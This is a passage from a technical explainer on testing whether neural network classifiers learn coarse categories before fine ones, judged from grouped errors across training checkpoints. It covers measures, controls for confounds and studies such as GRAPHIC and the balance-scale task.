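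The difference also falls, from 0.53 to 0.13, because fine knowledge has caught up. It measures the lead of coarse over fine knowledge, so it is zero for a network that makes no errors. A researcher should therefore plot both corrected accuracies and read the difference as the gap between them. The later share is uncertain because it is based on only 16 errors for the dog pictures, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 93 per cent.

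Researchers trying to make classifiers' mistakes milder have run into the same problem. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) scores a mistake by how far up a tree of classes one must go to reach a branch containing both the true and the predicted class. In the four-class tree, predicting cat for dog scores 1 and predicting car for dog scores 2. The average score over all mistakes is 2 − w, which rises here from 1.18 to 1.25, so the mistakes appear to have become worse.

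The average can also fall because a network makes more mild mistakes. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that existing methods lowered it largely in this way. If the later network changed 12 of its correct dog answers to "cat", its within-group share would rise from 75 to 86 per cent. Averaging over all pictures, with a score of 0 for correct ones, prevents this. For two levels, that average is the fine error rate plus the group error rate, or 0.65 at the early checkpoint and 0.20 at the later one. But it falls whenever fine accuracy rises, even if group accuracy stays the same. This is consistent with the objection in *Hier-COS* (2025) that it favours accurate classifiers without adequately capturing how severe their mistakes are.

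### Groups fixed in advance

These measures need a list of groups, and the safest is one written before the network made any errors. ImageNet comes with such a list because its classes are nouns from WordNet, a database of English that arranges concepts from general to specific. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) uses WordNet to sort the 1,000 classes into 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others.

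The chance that a random error stays within its group depends on the group's size. A random wrong answer to a picture of an artifact has a 521 in 999 chance of naming another artifact, but for a picture from the small group, the chance of staying in the group is only 79 in 999. Averaged over all classes, the chance is 43.7 per cent. After training, the convolutional network ResNet-50 chose the right label for 79 per cent of the pictures and the right group for 97.7 per cent. Random groups of the same three sizes gave 87.6 per cent, so most of the 97.7 per cent does not depend on which classes are grouped together. The share of errors that stayed within a group is more informative. It was 18.7 of the 21 percentage points of error, or 89 per cent, about twice the chance level.

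To compare speeds, Malashin and colleagues subtracted the chance level from each accuracy and divided by its final value. The curves for random groups and single classes coincided, as expected from the proof above, but the curve for the WordNet groups rose much sooner. ResNet-50 reached 95 per cent of its final accuracy on the WordNet groups in 6 epochs and on the random groups in 64. Narrower groups took longer. With only animal pictures, two groups needed 6 epochs and eighteen groups needed 48, compared with 46 and 114 for random groups of matching sizes. This is good evidence, drawn only from the network's answers, that networks of practical size learn coarse distinctions before fine ones.

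The formula for random groups assumes that the probability of a wrong answer falling in the correct class's group equals that group's share of all classes. This is nearly exact for 1,000 classes, but for a group of two among four classes it would give one half instead of one third. The formula also fitted poorly at the very start of training, because a network with random weights does not spread its answers evenly. The baseline for the earliest checkpoints should therefore account for how often the network gives each answer.

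Class groups defined by people may also fail to match which classes look alike. CIFAR-100 has 20 official superclasses of five classes each, including two called "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2". *ConfusionFlow* shows that a network confused pairs within vehicles 1 much more than pairs within vehicles 2 or pairs across the two. Pairs involving the streetcar were exceptions, which suggests that the official boundary is in the wrong place. Malashin and colleagues saw a weaker effect on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, which they attributed to the superclasses being loosely defined and small. A low score on official groups may therefore mean that the network has no coarse concepts or that it has different ones.

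### Groups found in the errors

The alternative is to derive the groups from the errors. All the usual methods remove the correct answers on the diagonal of the confusion matrix and treat the rest as a network of classes, where more frequent confusions form stronger links.

The simplest way to find groups is to reorder the confusion matrix. A researcher or an algorithm rearranges the rows and columns in the same way until the large counts lie close to the diagonal, where groups appear as dense square blocks. Alsallakh and colleagues built a visual tool called Blocks that offers several algorithms for this. The user can choose how many blocks the tool outlines, and can select a block and reorder it to look for smaller blocks inside.

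Spectral clustering finds groups by calculation instead of by inspection. It looks for patterns, with one number per class, that are only rescaled when multiplied by the table of links. At the early checkpoint in the example, the links are 45 between dog and cat and between car and truck, and 5 between all other pairs. Multiplying this table by the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 55 times the same pattern, which reflects only that every class has errors. Multiplying it by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 35 times that pattern. This is the next largest factor, and the pattern's signs separate animals from vehicles. With more groups, the algorithm uses several patterns as coordinates and groups classes that lie close together.

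Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *HD-CNN*, built a classifier that first sorts a picture into a coarse category and then passes it to a specialist. To find the categories, they set aside 10,000 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training pictures, balanced across classes, and trained a network on the rest. They converted the network's confusions on the reserved pictures into distances between classes, averaged the two directions for each pair, and applied spectral clustering. The method does not determine the number of groups, so they tried 5, 9, 14 and 19. Nine overlapping groups gave the best classification, but because this number was chosen for accuracy, it may not match the number of distinctions the original network had drawn.

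Community detection can choose the number itself. It searches for the division with the highest modularity, the fraction of links that fall inside groups minus the fraction expected if links were random. For errors, with t the total number of errors,

Q = sum over groups of [ errors inside the group / t − (errors on pictures from the group × errors that name the group) / t² ].

The subtracted term uses how often the network predicts each group, so a class that is often predicted by mistake does not by itself create a community. The Louvain algorithm, a widely used search described in *MetaShift* (2022), starts with every class in its own group and moves classes between groups as long as a move raises Q. It then merges each group into a single point and repeats the process on those points. *Visual Confusion Label Tree For Image Classification* (2019) ran a hierarchical search of this kind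 on CIFAR-10 and ended with two coarse communities.

Modularity is useful for finding groups but awkward for tracking them across checkpoints. In the example, animals and vehicles each account for half of all errors, both as the true class and as the network's answer, so the expected fraction is 0.5 and Q is w − 0.5. Q therefore falls with w, from 0.32 to 0.25 between the checkpoints. Fröhlich and colleagues follow a convention that values above 0.3 indicate meaningful groups. By that rule, the groups would no longer count as meaningful at the later checkpoint, even though the network had become better at separating them. Modularity also scores evenly spread errors below zero, because its random baseline includes correct answers, such as a dog labeled as a dog. The score is −0.17 for the four classes in the example, but only −0.005 for 100 classes in two equal groups.

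The division with the highest modularity may not be the right one. On one test problem in *Simplified Energy Landscape for Modularity Using Total Variation* (2017), about a quarter of the divisions the search found had higher modularity than the true division.

Assortativity answers a different question, how well the links respect groups that the researcher supplies. Fröhlich and colleagues first compute the average link between each pair of groups, so that large groups do not dominate, and scale the resulting table E so that its entries sum to 1. Then

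r = (T − S) / (1 − S),

where T is the sum of E's diagonal, the part of the links within groups, and S is the value of T expected from the groups' totals alone. If all errors stay within groups, r is 1, and if they ignore the groups it is close to 0. In the example it is 0.64 at the early checkpoint and 0.50 at the later one. It too looks only at how errors are distributed and not at how many there are, so a plot of r needs the corrected accuracies beside it.

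### Finding and testing groups on the same errors

A group that an algorithm finds in a set of errors will always look good on those errors, because the algorithm chose it to fit them. For example, ten classes can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. If a network's errors have no structure, then for any one split chosen beforehand, the true and predicted classes should be in the same group in 44 per cent of errors. For the best of the 126 splits, luck alone would raise that to roughly 53 per cent with 200 errors, and roughly 62 per cent with 50. With 100 classes, there are far more splits to search.

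The remedy is to find the groups using some errors and score them on others. The simplest way is to split the held-out pictures into two halves. An algorithm proposes the groups and their number from the errors on one half, and the researcher computes G* and F* only on the other. This removes the effect of luck in the choice of pictures, but the errors on both halves still come from the same network. If that network happened to learn a tendency to give a particular wrong answer, the tendency would appear in both.

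A stronger test takes the groups from one training run and scores them on runs with different starting weights and picture orders. It again uses fresh pictures, because a mislabelled or ambiguous picture can cause the same error in every run. The groups can come from the last checkpoint of the first run, where they are usually clearest, and be scored at every checkpoint of the others. If the groups also appear in the other runs, they come from the data and the training method rather than from one network. A permutation test, which compares the score with the scores of many random groupings of the same sizes, can then show how unusual it is.

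Kang and Lin computed their CIFAR-10 trees to describe a trained classifier, and most of the groups in this literature were computed for the same purpose. A second set of errors isn't needed for description, but it is needed to support the claim that a network has learned a category.

### AlexNet's blocks

Alsallakh and colleagues drew attention to grouped errors during training by finding them in trained networks. They took publicly available ImageNet networks, computed their confusion matrices on validation pictures, and reordered the rows and columns by similarity. In every case, two large blocks contained more than 98 per cent of the errors. One held natural objects such as plants and animals, and the other held artifacts such as vehicles and devices. Each block contained smaller blocks. Ordering the classes by WordNet produced the same structure, although the networks had not used its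 hierarchy in training.

With about 522 artifacts and 478 other classes, chance would put 50 per cent of the errors inside the blocks, so the result is far too strong to be luck. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, though, because the groups were found from the errors themselves, which tends to put the boundary where few errors cross it. Malashin and colleagues' four networks, scored on three groups fixed in advance, kept 88 or 89 per cent of their errors within groups. Two groups also leave fewer boundaries to cross than three, and it is hard to tell how much of the gap each difference explains.

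To see how the pattern arose, Alsallakh and colleagues trained AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and compared its confusion matrices after the first epoch, the second and the last. The major blocks were already visible after one epoch. During the second, the blocks became more distinct and subgroups emerged within them. By the end, most of the remaining confusions lay within narrow groups. *Understanding the Error Structure as a Key to Regularize Convolutional Neural Networks*, a later summary of the work by Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, orders the matrix by WordNet from the start and describes three broad groups (organisms, artifacts and food) that also emerged early.

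This order matches the prediction of the theory of progressive differentiation, which has been proved only for far simpler networks. But two matrices from the first two epochs are too few to trace how the blocks formed. The network had seen more than a million pictures by the end of the first epoch, and nothing was recorded before then.

### GRAPHIC: confusion matrices from every layer

The most detailed recent study of this kind is by Fröhlich and colleagues, whose method, GRAPHIC, builds confusion matrices from the predictions of linear probes. The probe for each layer assigns every image one of the 100 CIFAR-100 labels, and its errors on images it has not seen give a confusion matrix for that layer. This works even for layers that don't output labels themselves.

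The meaning of the matrix depends on which labels the probe was trained on. A probe trained on the true labels measures how well a weighted sum of a layer's activations can separate the classes. Early in training, such a probe on the final layer was more accurate than the network because it had received extra training. A probe trained on the labels that the network currently outputs learns to imitate the network, including its mistakes, and is no more accurate than the network. Fröhlich and colleagues prefer the second kind of probe for studying how a network learns, and used it for their main results on groups.

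The study trained ResNet-50 from random weights for 71 epochs and fitted probes after each of its four main blocks of layers at every fifth epoch, 15 checkpoints in all. It used four fifths of the training pictures to fit the probes and the rest to compute the confusion matrices. The network had already trained on all of these pictures, so the study repeated the analysis on separate validation pictures. The groups were similar but had more links between them, and the groups for trees and scenery merged in the final layer at the end of training.

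The study follows the final layer through three checkpoints:

| Epoch | Network's accuracy | Pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14% | a few classes attract most wrong answers |
| 26 | 54.95% | groups such as humans, trees and animals, still heavily linked |
| 71 | 70.26% | more and narrower groups, with fewer errors between them |

After the first epoch, ResNet-50 answered "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum" far more often than any other class. Fröhlich and colleagues call such classes hubs. The image transformer had different hubs, and the experiment with reordered pictures showed that hubs depend partly on the order in which the network sees the pictures. Hubs do not predict the later groups well, and the three in ResNet-50 ended up in different communities.

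Even at this point, errors tended to stay within one of two broad groups. The study sorted the 20 superclasses into natural things (70 of the 100 classes) and man-made things (the other 30). The assortativity of this split was already fairly high after one epoch and rose with training. Given the hubs, the early value probably reflects a network that tends to predict "keyboard" for man-made things and "sea" or "possum" for natural ones. This is a coarse distinction of a sort, but the network gets only about 3 labels in 100 right at that stage and is far from having a settled concept of nature.

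The official superclasses did much worse. Their assortativity increased during training and was higher in deeper layers, but stayed relatively low throughout. The communities the algorithm found did not match the superclasses either. For instance, CIFAR-100 splits mammals into several superclasses by size and habitat, while a person would see one group. A researcher who had tested only the official superclasses might have concluded that the network's errors had little structure.

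Group size complicates the comparison between 2 groups and 20. Every error within a superclass is also an error within its natural or man-made group, so the broad split captures at least as many errors. Assortativity corrects for the amount expected by chance, but Fröhlich and colleagues still attribute part of the broad split's high value to group size. They also tested six intuitive groups, such as terrestrial animals, aquatic animals, and everyday objects together with vehicles. This division scored between the other two, close to the broad split. Random groups of the same sizes scored near zero in all layers and at all epochs, with the two-group version slightly below zero, so group size alone cannot explain the result. People chose the natural and man-made groups rather than extracting them from the errors, so the circularity described above does not apply to them.

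The modularity curves need more careful interpretation. In the last layer, modularity rose in steps, together with accuracy, because a rule lowered the learning rate whenever progress stalled. A sudden improvement in the grouping can therefore come from the training schedule, so it helps to record the learning rate at every checkpoint. In the transformer, modularity on the training pictures became high between epochs 600 and 800 because hardly any errors were left to group.

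Fröhlich and colleagues tested the method's stability by fitting the probes with five random seeds, and the modularity hardly changed. But they used the same trained network each time, so the test doesn't show whether another ResNet-50 would form the same groups. The changed hubs suggest that at least the earliest errors would differ.

Some of the strongest links between classes came from the pictures themselves. The network often confused maples with oaks, and the maples in CIFAR-100 are mostly in autumn colours while the oaks are mostly green. When the researchers recoloured three autumn maples green, the network called two of them oaks and the third a willow. It also had trouble telling apart man, woman, boy, girl and baby. So did 31 people who labelled the same validation pictures, though they made fewer errors. The correct label cannot be determined from some pictures, so confusions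 like these can persist to the end of training however well the network learns. They should not count as evidence of a half-formed concept.

In the strangest case, the probe in the second block of layers often classified flatfish as men but not men as flatfish, and the algorithm placed flatfish in the community of humans. Many of the flatfish pictures show an angler holding up a catch. By the last block, flatfish were no longer in that community, so an analysis of only the network's final answers could easily have missed the link. Methods that average the two directions of confusion before looking for groups, as Yan and colleagues did, can also easily miss it, because averaging halves the weight of a strong error in one direction.

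## Excluding simpler explanations of grouped errors

ResNet-50 misclassified flatfish as men because the pictures included anglers, so the error is not evidence of a category containing both. Confusions between dogs and cats may also have simple explanations. One label may be common, the pictures may look alike, the labels may be wrong, or the grouping may fit the errors by chance. Each explanation predicts something that a coarse concept does not, so a researcher can test them one at a time.

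### Common labels

Suppose a test set contains 400 dogs, 400 cats, 100 cars and 100 trucks, and a network answers "dog" whatever the picture shows. It makes 600 errors, 400 of which are cats called dogs. So 67 per cent of its errors fall within the correct group (animals or vehicles), twice the share expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong classes.

Networks go through a similar phase early in training, when their outputs approach the optimal constant solution, the average of the targets. With training pictures in the proportions above, that average is 0.4 for dog, 0.4 for cat and 0.1 for each vehicle. Because dog and cat are tied, tiny differences decide the top answer. The network might call half of all pictures dogs and the other half cats. The within-group share is again 67 per cent, and the rows for dogs and cats look just like those of a half-formed animal concept. Only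 the rows for cars and trucks differ, because the network labels those pictures as dogs or cats too.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) examines this phase in linear networks, convolutional networks and people. In the task, each of eight inputs had three correct labels, one from each level of a hierarchy. If each level splits the inputs in half, a top-level label applies to four inputs, a middle one to two and a bottom one to a single input. The optimal constant solution then scores these labels 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

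To detect the phase, the study used a correct-rejection score, which considers only the labels that do not apply to an input:

correct rejection = sum of (1 − ŷ)(1 − y) / sum of (1 − y)

Here ŷ is the learner's score for a label, y is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it does not, and the sums run over the labels at one level. A learner that rejects every wrong label scores 1. In the halving hierarchy, the optimal constant solution, which ignores the input, scores 0.5 at the top level, 0.75 in the middle and 0.875 at the bottom. A learner that has learned only the broadest distinction scores 1, 0.83 and 0.89. The top level has the lowest of the three scores in the first case and the highest in the second, so it can be used to tell them apart.

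The theory explains why the phase comes first. A bias term is a number that a unit adds to its weighted sum regardless of the input, so it works like an extra input that is always on. Since all items share this input, it strengthens the common mode, in which all items are alike. In the four-item example, a bias in the first layer would cut the half-time of the common mode from 1.49τ to about 0.60τ but leave the half-time of the animal–plant mode at 2.15τ. Rubruck and colleagues prove that the common mode is the strongest whenever it is a mode of both inputs and targets and all items are positively similar to one another in both. The bias has this effect even if it starts at zero. A bias on the output units acts even faster, because small weights do not slow its growth.

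Linear networks without bias terms skipped the phase on this task, probably because the two main branches of the halving hierarchy share no labels. The common mode and the top split therefore have equal strength, and the network learns them together.

The study trained the convolutional networks on eight classes of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and gave each class the three labels of an item in the hierarchy. Early in training, the outputs hardly differed between pictures, and the correct-rejection scores approached those of the optimal constant solution. Eight CIFAR-10 classes gave the same result. But most classifiers learn one label per picture. A smaller experiment with two digits, one twice as common as the other, is closer to that case. The average output again moved towards the optimal constant solution, with both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss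 for classifiers.

The convolutional networks still went through the phase without bias terms, because pictures of different classes have much in common. The phase disappeared only when Rubruck and colleagues placed each digit class in its own region of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped. Networks trained on ordinary pictures are therefore likely to go through the phase even without bias terms.

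The human learners showed a similar bias. Ten people spent about an hour a day for three days learning which three plants belonged to each of eight planets. They received feedback after every attempt and tried again until they were right. At first, their correct-rejection score dropped for the top-level plants, meaning they chose the most common plants too readily. Another 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. The study cannot establish whether the bias came from how people learn or from similarities between the planets. Either way, early errors that resemble a person's are not enough to show that a network has learned a category.

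The simplest control is the balanced test set recommended in the previous section. If the groups are also equal in size, any network that ignores the picture has a within-group share at the chance level, however often it gives each label. For example, if it gives each of the two animal labels 40 per cent of the time and each of the two vehicle labels 10 per cent of the time, the share is 67 per cent for pictures of animals, 11 per cent for vehicles and 33 per cent overall, which is the chance level. Reporting only the animals would make the network falsely appear to group its errors.

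When balancing is impossible, the researcher can calculate the share that an image-blind network would have. Draw a true class and one of the network's answers independently of each other. Let A be the probability that they belong to the same group and B the probability that they are the same label. The expected share is then

(A − B) / (1 − B).

For the network that always predicts "dog", A is 0.8 and B is 0.4, which gives 67 per cent, so there is no excess to explain. Another control, which takes more compute, is to retrain the network with vehicles as the common classes. The retrained network should mislabel animals as cars and trucks if label frequency caused the confusion, but most errors should still stay within the groups if the network had learned to separate them.

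An untrained network can favor one class even when the training labels are balanced. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) passed CIFAR-10 pictures of dogs and cats through untrained two-layer convolutional networks. Networks with tanh units and average pooling, which averages the activations in each patch, usually split the pictures about evenly between the two classes. Networks with ReLUs and max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each patch, usually assigned nearly all the pictures to the same class. Adding layers amplified an existing bias but did not create one.

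This bias also limits accuracy. If a model gives the same label for 70 per cent of its answers in a test with four balanced classes, at most 25 per cent of all its answers can be correct uses of that label. The other answers can add at most 30 per cent, so accuracy cannot exceed 55 per cent. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) found in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* that an untrained ResNet-50 gave one CIFAR-10 class almost all the probability. Within the first epoch, the average probability for each class moved to about 0.1, which matches the class frequencies, but the top answers took longer to change. Researchers should therefore also save a checkpoint before the first update.

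### Pictures that look alike

Even a one-layer network can confuse dogs with cats just because their pictures are similar, as the calculation for correlated inputs showed. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), reports that a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels, separated four animal classes of CIFAR-10 from its four object classes with about 75 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Its accuracy was only about 58 per cent when one group was airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer and the other was the remaining five classes. Animals and objects are therefore easier to tell apart from the pixels than two arbitrary groups are, even before a network has learned any category.

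Nakkiran and colleagues then asked how much of a convolutional network's early success the linear classifier could explain. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let F be the network's answer, L the linear classifier's answer and Y the correct one. The part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains is

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

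where the last term is what F still tells about Y once L is known. When the network had just reached the linear classifier's accuracy on animals and objects, μ was 80 per cent of I(F; Y). A random classifier of the same accuracy explained only 31 per cent. These figures come from the appendix, and the main text attaches the same pair to the other split, where the appendix has 74 and 2 per cent. On either reading, a weighted sum of pixels accounts for most of what the network can do at this point.

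The result shows that a linear classifier agrees with most of the network's successes, not that the network itself computes a linear function. The network was also trained with the two groups as labels, whereas a network trained on four separate labels has to learn the grouping without labels for it. Nakkiran and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the result extends to more than two labels. An early separation of animals from vehicles should count as a learned category only after the researcher has compared it with how well the pixels alone separate the two groups.

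Three baselines are useful for this:

- A linear classifier trained on the same pixels and the same four labels shows which errors can arise without hidden layers.
- A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each test picture the label of the most similar training picture. It shows which errors follow from overall resemblance.
- A linear probe on a copy of the network with untrained weights shows what the arrangement of layers provides before any learning.

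Comparing the network with a pixel classifier is fair only when both have the same fine accuracy. The early checkpoint in the previous section labelled 45 per cent of pictures correctly and got the group right for 90 per cent. Suppose a pixel classifier also labels 45 per cent correctly but gets the group right for only 70 per cent. Both then have a corrected fine accuracy of 0.27, but the corrected group accuracy is 0.80 for the network and 0.40 for the pixel classifier. Pixel similarity would then account for 0.13 of the 0.53 gap between the network's corrected group and fine accuracies. If the pixel classifier never reaches the network's fine accuracy, an earlier checkpoint of the network can be used instead.

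Comparing the two classifiers picture by picture also helps. Of 400 pictures, this baseline puts 120 in the wrong group. If the network gets the group right for 90 of those 120, it must be using information that the baseline misses. If it fails on nearly all of them, it has probably learned little about the groups beyond what the baseline gets from the pixels. The measure μ quantifies this comparison when F, L and Y stand for groups instead of labels.

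If the network's errors are more strongly grouped than the pixel classifier's, the network does more than weigh pixels. The same comparison with nearest neighbours shows whether it does more than match whole pictures. If its errors are also more strongly grouped than the untrained probe's, training has improved the features that separate the groups. Separate dog and cat detectors could still produce these results, so they do not establish that the network has a single animal category. A network may also form such a category without exceeding the baselines, because pixels may reveal the same category.

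More varied test images make these baselines easier to beat. In *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015), when the images varied little, the confusion matrix of a raw-pixel classifier was about as similar to the human matrix as the deep networks' matrices were. The pixel classifier's similarity fell steeply as the variation increased. A network whose errors still stay within groups on more varied images is less likely to be relying on overall resemblance.

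### Blocks and graded similarity

Grouped errors can also come from similarities that involve no groups. The hypothetical network below classifies vehicles that differ mainly in size, and it most often confuses those closest in size.

| True class | motorcycle | car | van | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| motorcycle | 70 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| car | 20 | 52 | 20 | 8 |
| van | 8 | 20 | 52 | 20 |
| truck | 2 | 8 | 20 | 70 |

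The network confuses cars with vans exactly as often as with motorcycles, so the confusion rate does not change at the supposed border between small and large vehicles. Even so, if a researcher groups the motorcycle with the car and the van with the truck, 51 per cent of the errors fall within groups, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance, and corrected group accuracy exceeds corrected fine accuracy by 0.14.

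A network with a real coarse distinction and little fine knowledge would produce blocks. Cars and motorcycles would be hard to tell apart, and the network would mistake both for vans about equally rarely. In the table, it calls 20 cars vans but only 8 motorcycles. With more classes, the researcher can test for blocks by fitting an equation to all pairs of classes:

log(confusion rate) = a + b × similarity + c × same group

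"Same group" is 1 for pairs within a group and 0 for the rest. If c is clearly above zero, the network confuses members of a group more than their similarity predicts. Four classes give only six pairs, which is too few for this analysis, but CIFAR-100 gives 4,950. Pairs that share a class are not independent, so the usual significance test would overstate the significance of c, and the permutation test described below is safer.

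The similarity measure should come from outside the trained network, for example from people's ratings or the pixel classifier's confusions. Distances between the network's own activity patterns may already reflect the category. The equation's similarity term would then include the category's effect, and a real category could appear to have no effect of its own.

### Ambiguous and wrong labels

If 2 per cent of the dog pictures in the test set are labelled "cat" and 2 per cent of the cat pictures are labelled "dog", a perfect network is marked wrong on 2 per cent of these pictures, and all of its errors fall within the group. Such errors hardly matter at a checkpoint with 55 per cent errors, but they might account for most of the remaining errors at the end of training. Wrong labels cause errors on the same pictures at the last checkpoint and in every training run, often with high confidence,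 whereas errors due to a coarse concept should fade as the network learns the fine classes.

Rare, random label swaps in the training set affect the network's probabilities more than its confusion matrix, at least until the network starts memorising individual pictures. If 2 per cent of dog and cat pictures have their labels swapped this way, the best output for a clear picture of a dog is 0.98 for dog and 0.02 for cat, so the top answer is still dog.

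A loss function that gives less weight to examples with suspicious labels can itself create errors. Pellegrino and colleagues tested one that ignores any picture whose labelled class has a predicted probability of 0.1 or less. Early in training, it excluded most pictures outside the class the untrained network happened to favour, so accuracy stayed perfect on that class and poor on the others. It is safer to correct the labels, or at least those of the test pictures, and leave the training method unchanged.

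Several people can relabel the test pictures without seeing the original labels. The researcher then rescores the errors using only pictures on which nearly everyone agrees. If the within-group share of errors falls to chance, ambiguity probably explains the grouping. Asking each person about some pictures twice also shows how much their own answers vary. A network is unlikely to give stable answers for pictures that people label inconsistently. When Fröhlich and colleagues repeated questions about the ambiguous human classes of CIFAR-100, people gave the same answer only 83 per cent of the time. For one picture of a boy, 71 per cent of participants changed their answer.

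Comparing whole confusion matrices is a weaker check than comparing responses to the same pictures. Participants in *Comparing object recognition in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2021) also confused dogs with cats, so that confusion alone need not indicate an unfinished category. But people's success at recognising a picture correlated only weakly with a network's (0.03 to 0.13), while two of the networks correlated at 0.55 with each other. People and networks may therefore confuse the same classes for different reasons. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) subtracts one matrix from the other to show which answers people or networks give more often. This helps find confusions peculiar to a network, but only a comparison on the same pictures can show whether ambiguity caused them.

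### Chance groupings

Even a grouping chosen before the errors are examined may fit them by luck. A permutation test measures how likely a fit at least that good would be by chance. The researcher uses the same errors to score the chosen grouping and every other way of dividing the classes into groups of the same sizes. The p-value is the fraction of these groupings, including the chosen one, that score at least as high as the chosen one.

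The number of possible groupings sets the smallest p-value the test can produce. Eight classes form two groups of four in 35 ways, so p cannot fall below 1/35, or about 0.03, however clean the errors are. The ten CIFAR-10 classes, six animals and four vehicles, allow 210 splits of this shape and a minimum of about 0.005. Dog, cat, car and truck form two pairs in only three ways, so the minimum is 0.33 and the four-class example can never pass. Adding test pictures makes each score more precise but does not lower the minimum, which requires more classes.

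With 100 classes there are far too many groupings to try, so the researcher draws a random sample. If b of m random groupings score at least as high as the chosen one, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

With 9,999 random groupings, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0001. Extra training runs do not lower this limit, because they involve the same classes. If a researcher tests many checkpoints, she should compare the groupings by their highest scores across all checkpoints, since otherwise one checkpoint may pass by luck. If an algorithm found the groups, she also needs to score them on errors it did not use, as in the previous section.

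A low p-value means only that the grouping fits the errors unusually well. For the network that always answers "dog" on the unbalanced test set, pairing dog with cat gives a within-group share of 67 per cent, while pairing dog with either vehicle gives 17 per cent. The expected grouping has the highest share even though the network ignores the pictures. It also has the highest share for the vehicles sorted by size, at 51 per cent, compared with 28 and 21 per cent for the other two groupings.

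A different permutation can detect a constant answer by keeping the groups fixed and shuffling the network's answers among the pictures. This breaks any link between picture and answer but preserves how often the network gives each label. If every answer is "dog", shuffling changes nothing, so the share stays at 67 per cent and is not evidence of grouping. The vehicles sorted by size would also pass this test, because their errors do depend on the pictures, so neither permutation can replace the controls for similarity.

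| Explanation | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Common labels | Similar answers for every true class | Balanced test set, or retraining with other classes common |
| Bias before training | One label dominates, and it varies with the starting weights | Confusion matrix before the first update, several runs |
| Similar pictures | A pixel classifier fails on the same pictures | Pixel, nearest-neighbour and untrained baselines at equal fine accuracy |
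| Graded similarity | No jump in confusion at the group border | Comparison of equally similar pairs within and across groups |
| Ambiguous or wrong labels | Errors on the same pictures persist in every run | New labels from several people |
| Chance grouping | Many other groupings score as high | Permutation of classes among groups |

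## Deciding whether a category formed in a stage or gradually

A grouping of errors that survives all these controls may have formed in a stage or gradually. In a stage, the network moves from one stable pattern of errors to another within a short time. In gradual formation, its sensitivity to the groups grows a little with every update. Psychologists have long debated the same question about children learning how a balance scale works, and since 1989 about neural networks trained on the same task. Both sides infer what a learner knows from its wrong answers, so most of their arguments also apply to checkpoints.

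### The balance-scale task

Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget introduced the balance beam task in the 1950s. A child sees a beam with evenly spaced pegs on both sides of its pivot. One peg on each side holds some equally heavy weights, and a block keeps the beam still. The child predicts whether the beam would tip left, tip right or balance if the block were removed. The correct answer depends on the torque on each side, which is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the pivot.

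In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules. Under Rule I, a child compares only the numbers of weights. Under Rule II, she also compares distances, but only when the numbers of weights are equal. Under Rule III, she always considers both and guesses when they favour different sides. Under Rule IV, she compares the torques. Siegler used six types of item to tell the rules apart. The examples below give the number of weights times the distance for each side.

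| Item type | Left, right | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3×2, 3×2 | balance | balance | balance | balance |
| Weight | 3×2, 2×2 | left | left | left | left |
| Distance | 3×1, 3×2 | balance | right | right | right |
| Conflict-weight | 4×1, 1×2 | left | left | guess | left |
| Conflict-distance | 3×1, 2×2 | left | left | guess | right |
| Conflict-balance | 2×1, 1×2 | left | left | guess | balance |

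In the conflict-distance item, three weights at distance 1 have a torque of 3 and two weights at distance 2 have a torque of 4, so the right side drops. A child using Rule I or Rule II says left, because there are more weights on the left. A child using Rule III is correct one time in three. The answer "left" counts against Rule IV but doesn't distinguish Rule I from Rule II. Only the distance items do, because a child using Rule I says they balance. This error is regular, like calling a cat a dog, and it shows which distinction the learner already makes and which she does not.

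Siegler gave each child 24 items, four of each type. McClelland and Jenkins (1991) report in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections* that he credited a child with a rule if fewer than four of her answers departed from it, and that about 90 per cent of the children fitted one of his four rules. This is weaker evidence for stages than it seems. Rules I and II differ only in their predictions for the four distance items. A child who gets two of those items right, and otherwise answers as both rules predict, departs from each rule twice and so meets the criterion for both. A child halfway through a gradual change from Rule I to Rule II would therefore be classified as using a rule.

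### McClelland's network

James McClelland's 1989 network has 20 input units, one for each possible number of weights (one to five) and each possible distance (one to five) on each side. The encoding doesn't indicate that four weights are more than three, so the network has to learn the order. Two hidden units receive only the weight inputs, and two receive only the distance inputs. All four connect to two output units, one for "left side down" and one for "right side down". When the beam balances, both outputs should be 0.5.

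To compare the network with children, McClelland and Jenkins turned its outputs into answers. If one output exceeded the other by more than 0.333, they counted that output's side as the answer, and otherwise they counted it as "balance". An analyst can then score the network against the four rules the same way Siegler scored a child.

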